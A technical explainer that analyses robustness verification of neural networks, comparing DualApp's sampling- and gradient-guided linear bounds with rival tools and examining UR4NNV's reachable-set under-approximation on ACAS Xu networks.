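Wu and colleagues explain why the tangent belongs near the end of the true domain. They prove that, for the upper line, if the function is concave beyond the true endpoint, the tangent at that endpoint is closer to the function throughout the true domain than a tangent at any point further out. The same holds for lower lines on the convex side. Because finding the true endpoint requires too much computation, DualApp uses the under-estimated endpoint instead.

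### A sigmoid neuron worked through

Suppose a sigmoid neuron has the approximation domain [−4, 1] and the true domain [−2.2, 0.6], and sampling gives [−2, 0.5]. The curve has slope 0.018 at −4 and 0.197 at 1, and the chord has slope 0.143, so this is Case I. The upper line is 0.731 + 0.143(x − 1).

The tangent at d ≈ −0.49 passes through the right end of the curve, (1, 0.731). Since −2 is to the left of d, DualApp keeps the tangent at −2:

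h_L(x) = 0.119 + 0.105(x + 2).

It is easy to check whether a linear bound is valid. The gap between a curve and a line can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. For an S-shaped function, this leaves at most four points to check, however long the interval is. *Certified but Private* (2026) uses this fact to keep the computation small enough for zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim about a network without revealing the network.

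Here the sigmoid has slope 0.105 only at −2 and 2, and 2 lies outside the domain. The line touches the curve at −2 and is below it at −4 (−0.091 versus 0.018) and at 1 (0.434 versus 0.731), so it never rises above the curve on this domain.

If the lowest value found by sampling had been −0.2, the tangent there would have reached 0.747 at x = 1, above the curve. DualApp would have rejected that tangent and used the one at −0.49.

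The under-estimate lets the verifier use the tangent at −2, which is closer to the sigmoid at both x = −2.2, the true lower end, and x = 0.6 than the tangent at −4, which it could draw without any samples. At x = −2.2, the sigmoid is 0.100, the tangent at −2 is 0.098 and the tangent at −4 is 0.050. At x = 0.6, the corresponding values are 0.646, 0.392 and 0.099.

The new line, the tangent at −2, is worse near −4, where it falls to −0.091 while the old line touches the curve. The true network never gives this neuron a value that low, but the verifier can't rule it out. If the verifier evaluated each line separately at the lowest point of its approximation domain, the new line would weaken the proof. The new line helps when the verifier substitutes the lines back to the inputs, because the worst input for the whole network often doesn't push this neuron to its lowest value.

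### Why a poor under-estimate can't break the proof

The proof depends only on the approximation domains, since the under-estimated domain only affects which valid line DualApp chooses. In the first hidden layer, the approximation domains contain the true ranges, and every line that DualApp draws is valid on them. The intervals computed from these lines therefore contain the true ranges in the second layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

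Xue and colleagues prove in detail that the chord in Case I is a valid upper bound. The gap h_U − σ is zero at both ends of the interval. It grows while the curve is less steep than the chord and then shrinks, so it never becomes negative. They leave the other lines to similar arguments. They also write that the method ensures soundness "statistically", which is probably a misprint for "statically", since the proof involves no probabilities.

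A poor under-estimate can still make the bound looser. Suppose the lowest value found for the example neuron is −0.6. The tangent at −0.6 passes the check because its value at x = 1 is 0.720, just below the curve. But at x = −2.2 it gives a lower bound of −0.012, which is looser than the 0.050 from the tangent at −4. The verifier might then fail to prove that a robust network is robust, but it would remain sound, even if l_under were a guess. Marzari and colleagues, by contrast, use sampled ranges as the domains themselves, so their guarantee depends on the samples.

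### Rival rules for drawing the lines

In the example, a verifier can use the tangent at any point from −4 to −0.49 as its lower line. Earlier tools choose this point using only the approximation domain.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced NeWise, which takes the tangent at the end of the approximation domain. The line is exact at that end, so the pair of lines covers the same range of values as the function. VeriNet takes the tangent at the midpoint, if it is valid. This minimises the area between the line and the curve, because the area under a line equals the length of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, and a lower bounding line cannot be above the curve there. DeepCert takes the tangent parallel to the chord.

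| Rule | Tangent at | Value at −4 | Value at −2.2 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeWise | −4 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| DualApp | −2 | −0.091 | 0.098 | 0.392 |
| DeepCert | −1.57 | −0.174 | 0.082 | 0.482 |
| VeriNet | −1.5 | −0.190 | 0.078 | 0.496 |
| The sigmoid itself | | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.646 |

None of the lines is closest to the curve everywhere. NeWise has the best value at the end of the approximation domain, DualApp at the lower end of the true domain, and VeriNet on the right.

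In Case III, VeriNet and DeepCert both use the tangents that pass through the opposite ends of the curve, which are the lines that DualApp falls back on. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that these lines can lose to NeWise's even though they enclose less area. Their network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its margin is

−σ(x₁ + x₂) + 7σ(x₁ − x₂).

Both sigmoids have the exact domain [−2, 2]. NeWise's lines give a lower bound of 0.177 on the margin, which proves the network robust, but the smaller-area lines give −0.079, which is inconclusive. (These bounds use the paper's rounded coefficients. Without rounding, they are 0.164 and −0.075.) The true minimum margin is 0.334, at (−1, 1), where the second sigmoid's input is −2, the lower end of its domain. Any error in that sigmoid's lower line at this point is multiplied by seven in the bound, but NeWise's line is exact there.

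The network in the earlier table shows the opposite. NeWise's lines produced the output errors of about 72% listed there, and Wu and colleagues reduced them to 67% and 49% by using the lines through the opposite ends.

No tool is clearly best on larger networks either. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepCert, VeriNet and an older tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 networks. VeriNet had the largest average certified lower bound on 13 and DeepCert on seven, and the two never differed by more than 3%. RobustVerifier had the smallest on all 20. In Xue and colleagues' main comparison of sigmoid networks, NeWise did better than these three tools on all ten convolutional networks, but worse than both DeepCert and VeriNet on five of the six fully connected ones.

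Zhang and colleagues therefore propose to judge lines by the output range of the whole network, which they call network-wise tightness. Finding the best lines is a non-convex optimisation problem, and they solve it only in special cases. For networks with one hidden layer, they search for the lines by gradient steps. For networks without negative weights, they prove that NeWise's rule is the best possible. There, every neuron takes its lowest value when all its inputs are lowest, and NeWise's lines are exact at the lower end.

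DualApp can be seen as NeWise's rule with the tangent point moved inwards. Xue and colleagues attribute its advantage to the new point being closer to the end of the true domain. That can't be the whole explanation, because DualApp's certified lower bound was still 10% larger than NeWise's on a network with a single hidden layer, where the approximation domain is already exact. That network was trained on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Random samples in hundreds of dimensions rarely come near the ends of a neuron's range, so DualApp's tangent points probably lay well inside it, closer to those of VeriNet and DeepCert. A compromise between the end and the middle of the range may suit many networks.

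No theorem guarantees that this compromise gives a better output bound. DualApp beat all four rivals in the published comparisons of certified lower bounds, but the earlier version also included an eight-layer convolutional network on which NeWise's bound was 3% larger.

### Fitting and optimising the lines

Lines can also be fitted directly to samples, as in two methods that Brandon Paulsen and Chao Wang published in 2022. A fitted line may cross the activation function between the samples, so the methods then use global optimisation to turn it into a sound bound. Xue and colleagues call this step very time-consuming. DualApp avoids it because its candidate lines are tangents to a function of known shape, so it can check each one with a single comparison.

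Another approach is to choose the lines that give the best final bound. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the margin. Any slope between 0 and 1 keeps a ReLU's lower line valid, so the bound is valid whenever the optimiser stops. In the small ReLU network at ε = 2, with the other lines unchanged, the best slope for the neuron a₂ is about 0.08, which raises the lower bound from −42 to −40.7.

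The gain can be larger when different neurons need different rules. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, the worst input puts the first sigmoid in the middle of its domain and the second at the end. Using the smaller-area line for the first and NeWise's line for the second raises the lower bound to 0.307, close to the true minimum of 0.334. An optimiser can find this combination, which a fixed rule that treats both neurons alike would miss. However, the verifier must recompute the bounds at each gradient step, while DualApp draws its lines once and spends the extra time running the network.

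Several lines on each side would follow the curve more closely than one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that piecewise-linear bounds can be more precise but are harder to reason about. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of constraints grows exponentially as such bounds pass through the layers, which is why most tools use a single line above the curve and one below.

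Other recent work extends linear bounds to more functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) covers functions such as Mish, which is not S-shaped. It fits a piecewise-linear curve to the function, extends the curve to envelopes above and below, and uses these to construct lines that can be optimised. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) covers recurrent networks, which process sequences and multiply a sigmoid of one value by a tanh of another. This product depends on two values, so its linear bounds are planes over a rectangle.

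Xue and colleagues expect that under-estimated domains could improve other rules. For example, an optimiser for S-shaped functions could start from DualApp's tangent points and move them within the valid range. The proof would remain sound, and the samples would only give the search a better starting point.

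## Does sampling or gradient descent estimate neuron ranges better, and at what cost?

DualApp can find a neuron's under-estimated domain by running the network on random inputs and recording the extreme values, or by taking one gradient step down and one up for each neuron. In the published comparisons, gradient steps led to larger certified lower bounds, while sampling took less time on large networks. Neither method finds the wider range for every neuron, and a wider range doesn't always lead to a better proof.

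The proof is sound with either method, and Marzari and colleagues list DualApp among the tools that use sampling but still give provable certificates.

### Recording extremes from random samples

The Monte Carlo algorithm estimates the ranges of all hidden neurons together:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the perturbation region.
2. Set every neuron's lowest recorded value to +∞ and its highest to −∞.
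3. Run the network on each input. At every hidden neuron, compare the pre-activation value with the two recorded values and replace either one if the new value lies beyond it.
4. After the last input, use the two recorded values as the ends of the neuron's under-estimated domain.

Wu and colleagues' printed listing seems to swap the two initial infinities, so the recorded values would never change.

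Let k₀ be the number of inputs and kᵢ the number of neurons in hidden layer i. One run of a fully connected network uses each weight once, so with m hidden layers the work is proportional to

n · (k₁k₀ + k₂k₁ + … + kₘkₘ₋₁).

Every run adds information about every neuron, so a network with more neurons doesn't need more runs.

### One step down and one step up

The gradient algorithm treats each neuron separately. Let z(x) be the neuron's pre-activation value on input x, and a the step length.

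1. Compute the gradient of z at the original input x₀ and keep only its signs.
2. Move against the gradient to x₀ − a · sign(∇z(x₀)), clip the result to the perturbation region, and run the network there. The value of z is the lower end of the domain.
3. Move with the gradient to x₀ + a · sign(∇z(x₀)), clip, and run the network again. The value of z is the upper end.

This is the fast gradient sign method, applied to a hidden neuron instead of the margin. If a is no larger than ε, the step can't leave the box around x₀, so clipping changes nothing. The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one unless it rounds to zero.

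A backward pass gives the gradient of one neuron with respect to all the inputs, so every neuron needs its own. For a neuron in layer i, the passes involve only the layers up to i. Wu and colleagues give the total work as proportional to

the sum over i of kᵢ · (k₁k₀ + k₂k₁ + … + kᵢkᵢ₋₁).

Doubling the width of every layer, including the input, makes a fixed number of samples take four times as much computation and the gradient steps eight times as much.

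These formulas leave out constant factors, which matter when choosing between the methods in practice. In a fully connected MNIST network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, one forward pass up to the last hidden layer takes 118,400 multiplications, so 1,000 samples take about 118 million. The gradient algorithm needs one backward and two forward passes per neuron. If it skips the first hidden layer, whose ranges are already exact, and a backward pass takes as many multiplications as a forward one, the total is about 124 million, nearly the same as for sampling.

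On a convolutional network they are not. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide over the image, so the layer has many neurons but few distinct weights. The smallest convolutional MNIST network in the DualApp benchmark has four layers, with five 3 × 3 filters in each of the first three, and 8,690 neurons in total. By the same count, 1,000 samples take about 270 million multiplications and the gradient steps about 3.3 billion, or 12 times as many. (A neuron in the third layer depends on a patch of only 7 × 7 pixels, so a program that ignored the rest of the image could save most of this work. The published algorithm doesn't do so.)

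The reported timings mostly follow this pattern. Xue and colleagues found the gradient version faster on small fully connected networks and slower on complex convolutional ones. The 2022 preprint describes it only as slower.

### Two inputs: sampling finds more

When a neuron depends on few inputs, random samples can come close to both ends of its range. In the small ReLU network from the first section, the true range of q₁ is [−36, 22] at ε = 2. On average, 1,000 uniform samples give about [−34.9, 21.3] and 10,000 give about [−35.7, 21.8]. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

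One gradient step of full length estimates the range of q₁ as [−36, 12]. Near the centre (0, 1), both neurons in the first layer are active and q₁ = 14x₁ − 4x₂. The downward step therefore goes to (−2, 3), where q₁ reaches its true minimum. The upward step goes to (2, −1), but along the way p₂ becomes negative and its neuron switches off. From then on q₁ = 8x₁ + 4x₂, so raising x₂ would increase q₁, but the step keeps lowering x₂ and ends at q₁ = 12.

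q₁ exceeds 12 in about 13% of the region, so 20 random inputs include at least one such point 94% of the time. A single gradient step doesn't guarantee a local optimum, although Wu and colleagues describe the gradient results as locally optimal. A second upward step of the same length, with the gradient recomputed at (2, −1), would reach (2, 1) and raise the upper end of the estimated range from 12 to 20.

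One can also combine the methods by keeping the lowest and highest values that either finds. With 1,000 samples and one full gradient step, this gives a range of about [−36, 21.3].

### Hundreds of inputs: gradients find more

If each input can change by up to ε, the value of a linear neuron with 784 inputs, all with weight 1, can change by up to 784ε in either direction. One full gradient step reaches this limit because the gradient's signs are correct for every input and don't change during the step.

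Random changes to the 784 inputs mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only ε√(784/3), or about 16.2ε. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so 1,000 samples reach about 52ε, which is 6.7% of the maximum possible sum, 784ε. Ten thousand samples reach about 62ε, and a million reach only about 79ε.

For N inputs with equal weights, 1,000 samples cover roughly 3.24/√(3N) of the range. The table applies this to neurons like those in the DualApp benchmark. A neuron in the second layer of a convolutional network depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, with three colour values per pixel in CIFAR-10.

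| Neuron | Input values it depends on | 1,000 samples cover | 10,000 samples cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer, MNIST | 25 | 37% | 43% |
| Second convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 | 75 | 22% | 25% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 784 | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3.4% | 4.0% |

Real weights are unequal, which raises these shares somewhat, because random samples are more likely to line up with a few large weights. Hidden neurons beyond the first layer are also not linear functions of the input. But the radii at which DualApp proves robustness are often small, about 0.006 for the five-layer fully connected MNIST network, and a smooth network is close to linear over such a small region. The linear calculation is probably a fair guide there.

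### DualApp against four rules for drawing lines

The main benchmark used the sampling version. Wu and colleagues picked 100 random images from each dataset, drew 1,000 samples around each image to guide the lines, and averaged the certified lower bounds. They compared the results with those of NeWise, DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier. Some of the results for sigmoid networks were:

| Network | DualApp | NeWise | VeriNet | DualApp time | Rivals' time |
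|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 0.05819 | 0.05698 | 0.05425 | 14.70 s | 0.98 s |
| MNIST, 8-layer convolutional | 0.11412 | 0.09559 | 0.08819 | 34.39 s | 11.89 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 fully connected | 0.00633 | 0.00575 | 0.00616 | 7.10 s | 0.79 s |
| Fashion MNIST, 1 × 50 fully connected | 0.03616 | 0.03284 | 0.03560 | 0.84 s | 0.02 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 0.02338 | 0.02289 | 0.02234 | 43.51 s | 10.53 s |
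| CIFAR-10, 3 × 700 fully connected | 0.00428 | 0.00348 | 0.00426 | 32.68 s | 10.85 s |

Xue and colleagues report that DualApp's gain over four other tools averages 10.64% across 16 sigmoid networks, with a maximum of 66.53%. Including RobustVerifier, the weakest of the four, raises the average considerably. DualApp's average gain was 21.4% over RobustVerifier, but 7.5% over DeepCert, 7.2% over NeWise and 6.4% over VeriNet. The maximum is also a gain over RobustVerifier, on the eight-layer MNIST network.

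DualApp offers less benefit to users who can run all four competing methods and keep the best result. Against the best competing method on each network, its median gain was 2.3%. The gain was much larger only on the eight-layer MNIST network, at 19.4%.

The preprint included a seventeenth sigmoid network, the eight-layer one trained on Fashion MNIST, on which DualApp lost to NeWise. DualApp's largest gain in the preprint, 71.22% over RobustVerifier, was also on this network. Xue and colleagues left it out, but this didn't inflate the average, which would have been 11.4% with it.

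On 16 networks with tanh or arctan activations, DualApp's bounds were 21% to 43% larger than NeWise's. They were at most 3.3% larger than the best competing method's, and they equalled DeepCert's on two CIFAR-10 networks with tanh.

The table of sample coverage suggests that some gains are small because the samples cover only a few per cent of a neuron's range. Both ends of the under-estimated domain then lie close to the neuron's value on the original image, so DualApp draws nearly the same lines as VeriNet. On fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with sigmoids, where coverage should be lowest, DualApp's bounds were only about 0.5% larger than VeriNet's. The gain was 2.5% to 4.7% on convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it was 1.5% to 5% on fully connected networks and 7% to 29% on convolutional ones.

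Coverage can't explain all of this, because the gains also grow with the depth of the convolutional networks, even though neurons in deeper layers depend on larger patches and so have lower coverage. Depth may matter because a slightly closer line in one layer narrows the approximation domains in every later layer.

### What the extra time buys

Wu and colleagues say that the extra time is negligible compared with the improvement. This is debatable for the four-layer MNIST network, where DualApp took 15 times as long as the other methods for a bound 2.1% larger than NeWise's. The extra time is easier to justify for deep networks. On the eight-layer MNIST network, DualApp took 2.9 times as long and its bound was 19.4% larger than the next best.

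The ratio falls with depth because the competing methods' running time grows faster than the sampling time. On the four-, five- and six-layer MNIST networks, DualApp's additional time was 13.7, 17.5 and 20.2 seconds, or about 1.6 milliseconds per neuron in each case. The complexity formula predicts a constant time per neuron when each neuron has a similar number of incoming weights.

These times probably overstate how long sampling has to take. A thousand runs of the four-layer network need about 0.3 billion multiplications, which one processor core can usually do in less than a second. The published listing loops over samples and neurons one at a time, and a program that processed many samples together would be much faster. The prototype may also repeat the sampling at each radius it tries while searching for the largest provable one. Both versions of the paper report the same times but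 list different workstations, so the ratios between the times are more reliable than the times themselves.

### DualApp against complete verification tools

Xue and colleagues also compared DualApp with α,β-CROWN and ERAN on 24 networks. α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, and ERAN is a collection of verification methods from ETH Zürich. They reported that DualApp improved the verified robustness ratio by 100% to 1,000%.

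These are relative increases. An improvement of 100% means twice as many proved images, and 1,000% means 11 times as many (for example, 22% of the images instead of 2%).

A ratio at a fixed radius can also change a lot when the certified lower bounds change only a little. Suppose a tool's certified lower bounds are normally distributed with mean 0.010 and standard deviation 0.001. At ε = 0.012, the tool proves 2.3% of the images robust. If every bound grows by 5%, it proves 7.7%, an improvement of more than 200%. Similar progress can therefore produce very different percentages under the two measures, though the two experiments also used different rivals.

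Later work confirms that the bounding lines could be improved. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that most progress on tight relaxations had been for piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, with less attention to sigmoid and tanh. It uses a simple search to tune the bounding lines to each verification problem, and reports an average improvement of 25% in the global lower bound over the state of the art. This figure measures improvement in a bound on the network's output, not in a certified radius, so it can't be compared with DualApp's 10.64%.

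### Did the preprint prefer sampling?

Wu and colleagues compared the two versions of DualApp on 16 sigmoid networks, eight fully connected and eight convolutional. Half of the 16 were trained on MNIST and half on Fashion MNIST. The gradient version gave a larger certified lower bound than the sampling version on every network, but it took longer.

Read literally, two other passages in the same preprint seem to say the opposite, that sampling is the more precise method. The list of contributions names the gradient algorithm and then the sampling algorithm, and says that "the latter" performed better in verification. The section that introduces the algorithms uses the same order and calls the former more efficient but less precise.

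The introduction, however, names sampling first and describes it as faster and gradients as more precise, which agrees with the experiments. The most likely cause of the contradiction is that an edit swapped the two names but left "former" and "latter" unchanged. The 2023 finding by Xue and colleagues that gradients give larger bounds therefore doesn't overturn an earlier measurement. The preprint may also seem to favour sampling because its main tables contain only the sampling version.

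The preprint says the bounds are larger because gradients can estimate the ranges more precisely, but the experiments on step length make this explanation doubtful.

### Why a shorter step can give a better proof

Wu and colleagues tested the settings of both algorithms on four networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Taking more samples kept raising the certified lower bound, but only very slowly beyond about 1,000 samples, while the running time grew in proportion to the number of samples. For gradient descent, they tried step lengths from 0.05ε to ε in increments of 0.05ε, and the bound was largest at about 0.45ε. The step length made almost no difference to the running time, since a short step needs the same number of passes as a long one.

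The preprint attributes the levelling-off to samples that can no longer improve the under-estimated domain. In the linear calculation, however, 1,000 samples cover only 6.7% of the range of a neuron with 784 equally weighted inputs. More samples would still widen the domain, but doubling their number would lengthen it by only about 6%.

It is harder to explain why a step of 0.45ε gives the best proof. If a neuron responds almost linearly, that step finds only 45% of its range, while a full step finds nearly all of it.

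One possible reason is overshooting. In the small ReLU network at ε = 2, suppose that the output f fed into another layer, so that DualApp needed its range. A full downward step repeats the failed one-step attack from the second section and ends at f = 2. A full upward step goes to (2, 3), where f has fallen from 6 at the centre to −12, so the estimated upper end is below the estimated lower end. A step of 0.4, or 0.2ε, gives an upper end of 8.8 and a lower end of 3.6. These are in the right order and the upper end is much better, though still far from the true maximum of 18.9. Including the value at the centre in the estimate would take no extra computation and would prevent the worst of these errors.

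Overshooting can't be the only reason, since the sampling version of DualApp also beat NeWise on the 1 × 50 Fashion MNIST network, where NeWise's tangents touch the curve at the exact ends of each range.

A network with two sigmoids shows how this can happen. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m(x) = 0.5 − σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂).

The margin's true minimum is 0.038, at (0, 1), so the network is robust. Each sigmoid has the exact domain [−2, 2]. A full gradient step finds this domain, and DualApp then draws the tangent at 2 above the first sigmoid and the tangent at −2 below the second. These give a lower bound of −0.052 on the margin, so the proof fails. With only two inputs, a thousand random samples reach about ±1.92, which gives a bound of about −0.04, so the proof still fails.

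A step of 0.5ε gives an estimated range of only [−1, 1]. The tangents at 1 and −1 give a lower bound of 0.038, which is the true minimum. A step of 0.45ε reaches ±0.9, where the tangents just cross the curve. DualApp therefore uses the tangents at about ±0.92 instead, which give a bound of 0.037 and still prove robustness.

The shorter step works because the sigmoids receive 1 and −1 at the worst input, halfway between the centre and the ends of their domains, and a line that touches the curve there has no error at that point. The first sigmoid lowers the margin most when x₁ + x₂ = 2, and the second when x₁ − x₂ = −2. No input meets both conditions, because the first requires x₁ = 1 and the second x₁ = −1, so the worst input is a compromise between them.

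In a large network, the worst input is a trade-off between many neurons, so few of them are likely to be at the end of their range. This would explain why the best step length lies between zero and ε. It would also explain why the number of samples and the step length affect the bound differently. In high dimensions, even 10,000 samples cover too little of the range to pass the best tangent point, so adding samples keeps helping. Gradient steps can pass it, so the bound rises with the step length up to about 0.45ε and then falls. If this is right, the gradient version does better mainly because the user can adjust the step length to place the tangent well.

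Neither paper tests this explanation directly. One could test it by computing exact ranges on a small network and moving the tangent points from the centre to the ends in equal steps. If the explanation is right, the best point should depend on the network, and 0.45ε is only a reasonable default. Wu and colleagues warn that better settings than 1,000 samples and 0.45ε may exist.

For a large convolutional network, taking 1,000 samples is faster than gradient descent, because computing a separate gradient for every neuron is slow. The samples also cover more of each neuron's range than they do in a fully connected network. For a fully connected network with a few hundred neurons, gradient steps take about as much time as sampling, or less, and give larger bounds. A user with time to spare can also try several step lengths on the same image and keep the largest radius proved.

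## Can whole regions of reachable outputs be under-approximated?

A gradient attack finds one output at a time, but some algorithms construct whole regions in which every point is an output the network can produce. These algorithms have refuted safety properties of small networks, sometimes much faster than exact verifiers. However, in a comparison on small networks with the usual box-shaped perturbation regions, one such algorithm was only about as effective as the gradient attack PGD.

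### Why the output region breaks into pieces

A layer's weights and biases can stretch, flatten and move a polytope, such as a triangle or a box, but the result is still a polytope. For each neuron, ReLU then collapses the part of the polytope with negative pre-activation values onto the plane where the value is zero, and leaves the rest where it is. This can produce two polytopes that meet at that plane, and their union need not be convex. The next neuron can split both of them, so a layer of D neurons can turn one polytope into as many as 2ᴰ.

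Many combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur. In the small ReLU network from the first section, only five of the 16 combinations occur at ε = 2. Exact methods still become slow quickly. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, ran an exact tool on a network with one hidden layer of four neurons. It took about 15 milliseconds at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.02 it had not finished after three days. Four neurons produce at most 16 pieces, so the number of pieces can't be the whole explanation. Kopetzki and Günnemann suspect the tool is slow because it describes polytopes by their flat sides, which makes ReLU slow to apply.

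### One random branch at a time

UR4NNV, the tool that Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, follows only one piece per run. It describes a polytope by its vertices (corners) and works as follows:

1. Start with the vertices of the input region and apply the layer's weights and biases to each one. This step is exact.
2. Take the layer's neurons one at a time. If a neuron's value has the same sign at every vertex, apply ReLU to each vertex.
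3. If the signs differ, choose the positive or the negative side at random. On the positive side, keep the positive vertices. Replace each negative vertex by a point where a line from it to a positive vertex crosses the zero plane. On the negative side, project the negative vertices onto the plane and replace the positive ones by crossing points.
4. After the last layer, check the polytope against the property. Stop if part of it is unsafe, and otherwise start again with new random choices.

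When a vertex has several possible crossing points, the algorithm picks the one farthest from those already chosen, which keeps the polytope large.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its pre-activation values form the triangle with vertices A = (2, 2), B = (4, 2) and C = (8, −2). The first coordinate is always positive, so only the second neuron's ReLU has any effect. The side AC crosses zero at (5, 0) and the side BC at (6, 0). The upper part of the triangle is a trapezoid of area 3 with vertices A, B, (6, 0) and (5, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. ReLU collapses the lower part to the line segment from (5, 0) to (8, 0), which extends beyond the trapezoid.

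If UR4NNV chooses the positive side, it keeps A and B and replaces C with either (5, 0) or (6, 0). Both choices give a triangle of area 2, which is two thirds of the trapezoid's area. If it chooses the negative side, it moves C to (8, 0) and replaces A and B with (5, 0) and (6, 0), which gives the whole segment. More runs can't cover the whole trapezoid, because the two possible triangles together cover only 2.67 of its 3 units of area.

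### Soundness and cost

Liang and colleagues prove that the polytope lies inside the true image. Each crossing point is on a line between two points of the original polytope, so it belongs to that polytope. The new vertices all lie on the chosen side of the plane, where ReLU is linear, so everything between them is reachable. Applying this argument to every layer shows that the network can produce every point in the final polytope.

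The crossing points are useful because a piecewise linear function takes its extreme values at corners of its pieces. For example, when ε = 2, the small network's margin is lowest at (2, 1.5), where an edge of the input region meets a fold. UR4NNV reaches this point if it replaces the corner (2, −1) with the crossing point on that edge and then keeps the positive sides.

With M vertices and D neurons, a ReLU layer takes O(DM²) time, because each neuron requires computing at most (M/2)² crossing points. This counts each crossing point as one operation, although it has D coordinates. The number of vertices doesn't grow from layer to layer, but it can be enormous at the input. A box over five inputs has 32 corners, while a box around a 784-pixel MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Starting from a smaller polytope inside the box would still be sound, but it would leave out most of the perturbation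 region.

### What a region adds to its corners

In robustness verification, an output is safe if the correct class scores higher than every other class. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the safe outputs form a convex set, and a polytope is safe if all its vertices are. A polytope can therefore refute robustness only if one of its vertices already does, so UR4NNV amounts to a way of choosing good test points.

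For other properties, checking the whole region can reveal violations that checking only its vertices would miss. Suppose one score must never be the highest. This score is 1 at two vertices, two rival scores are (1.5, 0) at one vertex and (0, 1.5) at the other, and all remaining scores are below 1. Both vertices satisfy the property, but halfway between them the score is still 1 and both rivals are 0.75, which violates the property.

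A computed region can also be reused. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which computes exact output sets, notes that the sets computed for one safety property can be used to check another property with the same inputs.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It outputs a score for each of five possible manoeuvres and recommends the one with the lowest score.

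The experiment had 44 tasks, each pairing a network with a safety property. In 36 of them the property was φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The comparison included Marabou (a successor to Reluplex), a method that computes exact output sets as star sets, and three over-approximation methods. The last two columns show the results of running UR4NNV first and passing on only the tasks it had not settled.

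| Method | Settled alone | Time alone | Settled after UR4NNV | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 44 | 52,515 s | 44 | 10,861 s |
| Reluplex | 41 | 280,901 s | 42 | 65,946 s |
| UR4NNV | 39 | about 1,100 s | | |
| Exact star sets | 38 | 506,664 s | 40 | 59,212 s |
| Zonotopes | 0 | 1.4 s | 39 | 1,140 s |
| Abstract domain | 0 | 4.5 s | 39 | 1,143 s |
| Approximate star sets | 0 | 798 s | 39 | 1,936 s |

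The zeros are weak evidence about how well over-approximation works. An over-approximation alone can't prove that a property fails, and Marabou's results show that the property fails in 43 of the 44 tasks, so these methods could have settled at most one task. They do better when properties hold. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool that implements them, reports that for property φ₃, zonotopes proved 2 of the 45 networks safe, the abstract domain proved 19, and approximate star sets proved 29.

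UR4NNV's own count is somewhat generous, because each task got 20 attempts of up to one minute and counted as settled if any of them succeeded. The time in the table appears to be an average for one attempt. Liang and colleagues also compared versions of the algorithm on ten tasks that UR4NNV had already settled. The basic version succeeded in 85 of 200 attempts. The best version, which takes the neurons in random order and always keeps the positive side, succeeded in 181. But always keeping the positive side leaves some pieces unexplored, and on one network this version succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts, while the basic version succeeded in all 20.

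The 79% saving in Marabou's time is substantial, but another search for counterexamples might have saved as much. The experiment included neither a gradient attack nor random sampling as a separate method. One run of UR4NNV took about 0.13 seconds. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, so an ordinary processor core could test roughly 10,000 inputs in that time. UR4NNV itself tests random inputs after its last run, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many violations this check found.

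At least six of the tasks were easy. UR4NNV settled the three φ₃ and three φ₄ tasks in about 0.13 seconds per property. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) had searched ACAS Xu networks exactly, one linear piece at a time, and found the violations of φ₃ and φ₄ in the first piece it examined. It found most violations of φ₂ within 10,000 pieces. On seven φ₂ tasks, the best version of UR4NNV averaged 24 to 326 runs per task when it succeeded. Jumping at random between pieces may therefore be more efficient than moving between neighbouring ones, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

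Marabou's 52,515 seconds also no longer reflects how long exact tools take. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool took one to two seconds on each of several violated ACAS Xu instances. UR4NNV averaged about 29 seconds per φ₂ task, though on different hardware.

### The "confidence level" is not a probability

If UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports that the property holds with a confidence level. To calculate this level, the tool combines the polytopes from all its runs into their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It also feeds the network random inputs. The confidence level is the share of the resulting outputs that lie in the hull.

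The hull can contain unreachable outputs, so it is not an under-approximation. In the triangle example, the hull of all the possible results has area 5, but the reachable outputs have area 3. The hull contains (6, 0.5), for instance, which no point of the triangle produces. Liang and colleagues use the hull because they can prove that, with unlimited runs, it covers the entire image of a ReLU layer. The polytopes may never cover it, as the missing part of the trapezoid shows. Because they use the hull, a sampled output can count towards the confidence level even if no run has found a polytope that contains it.

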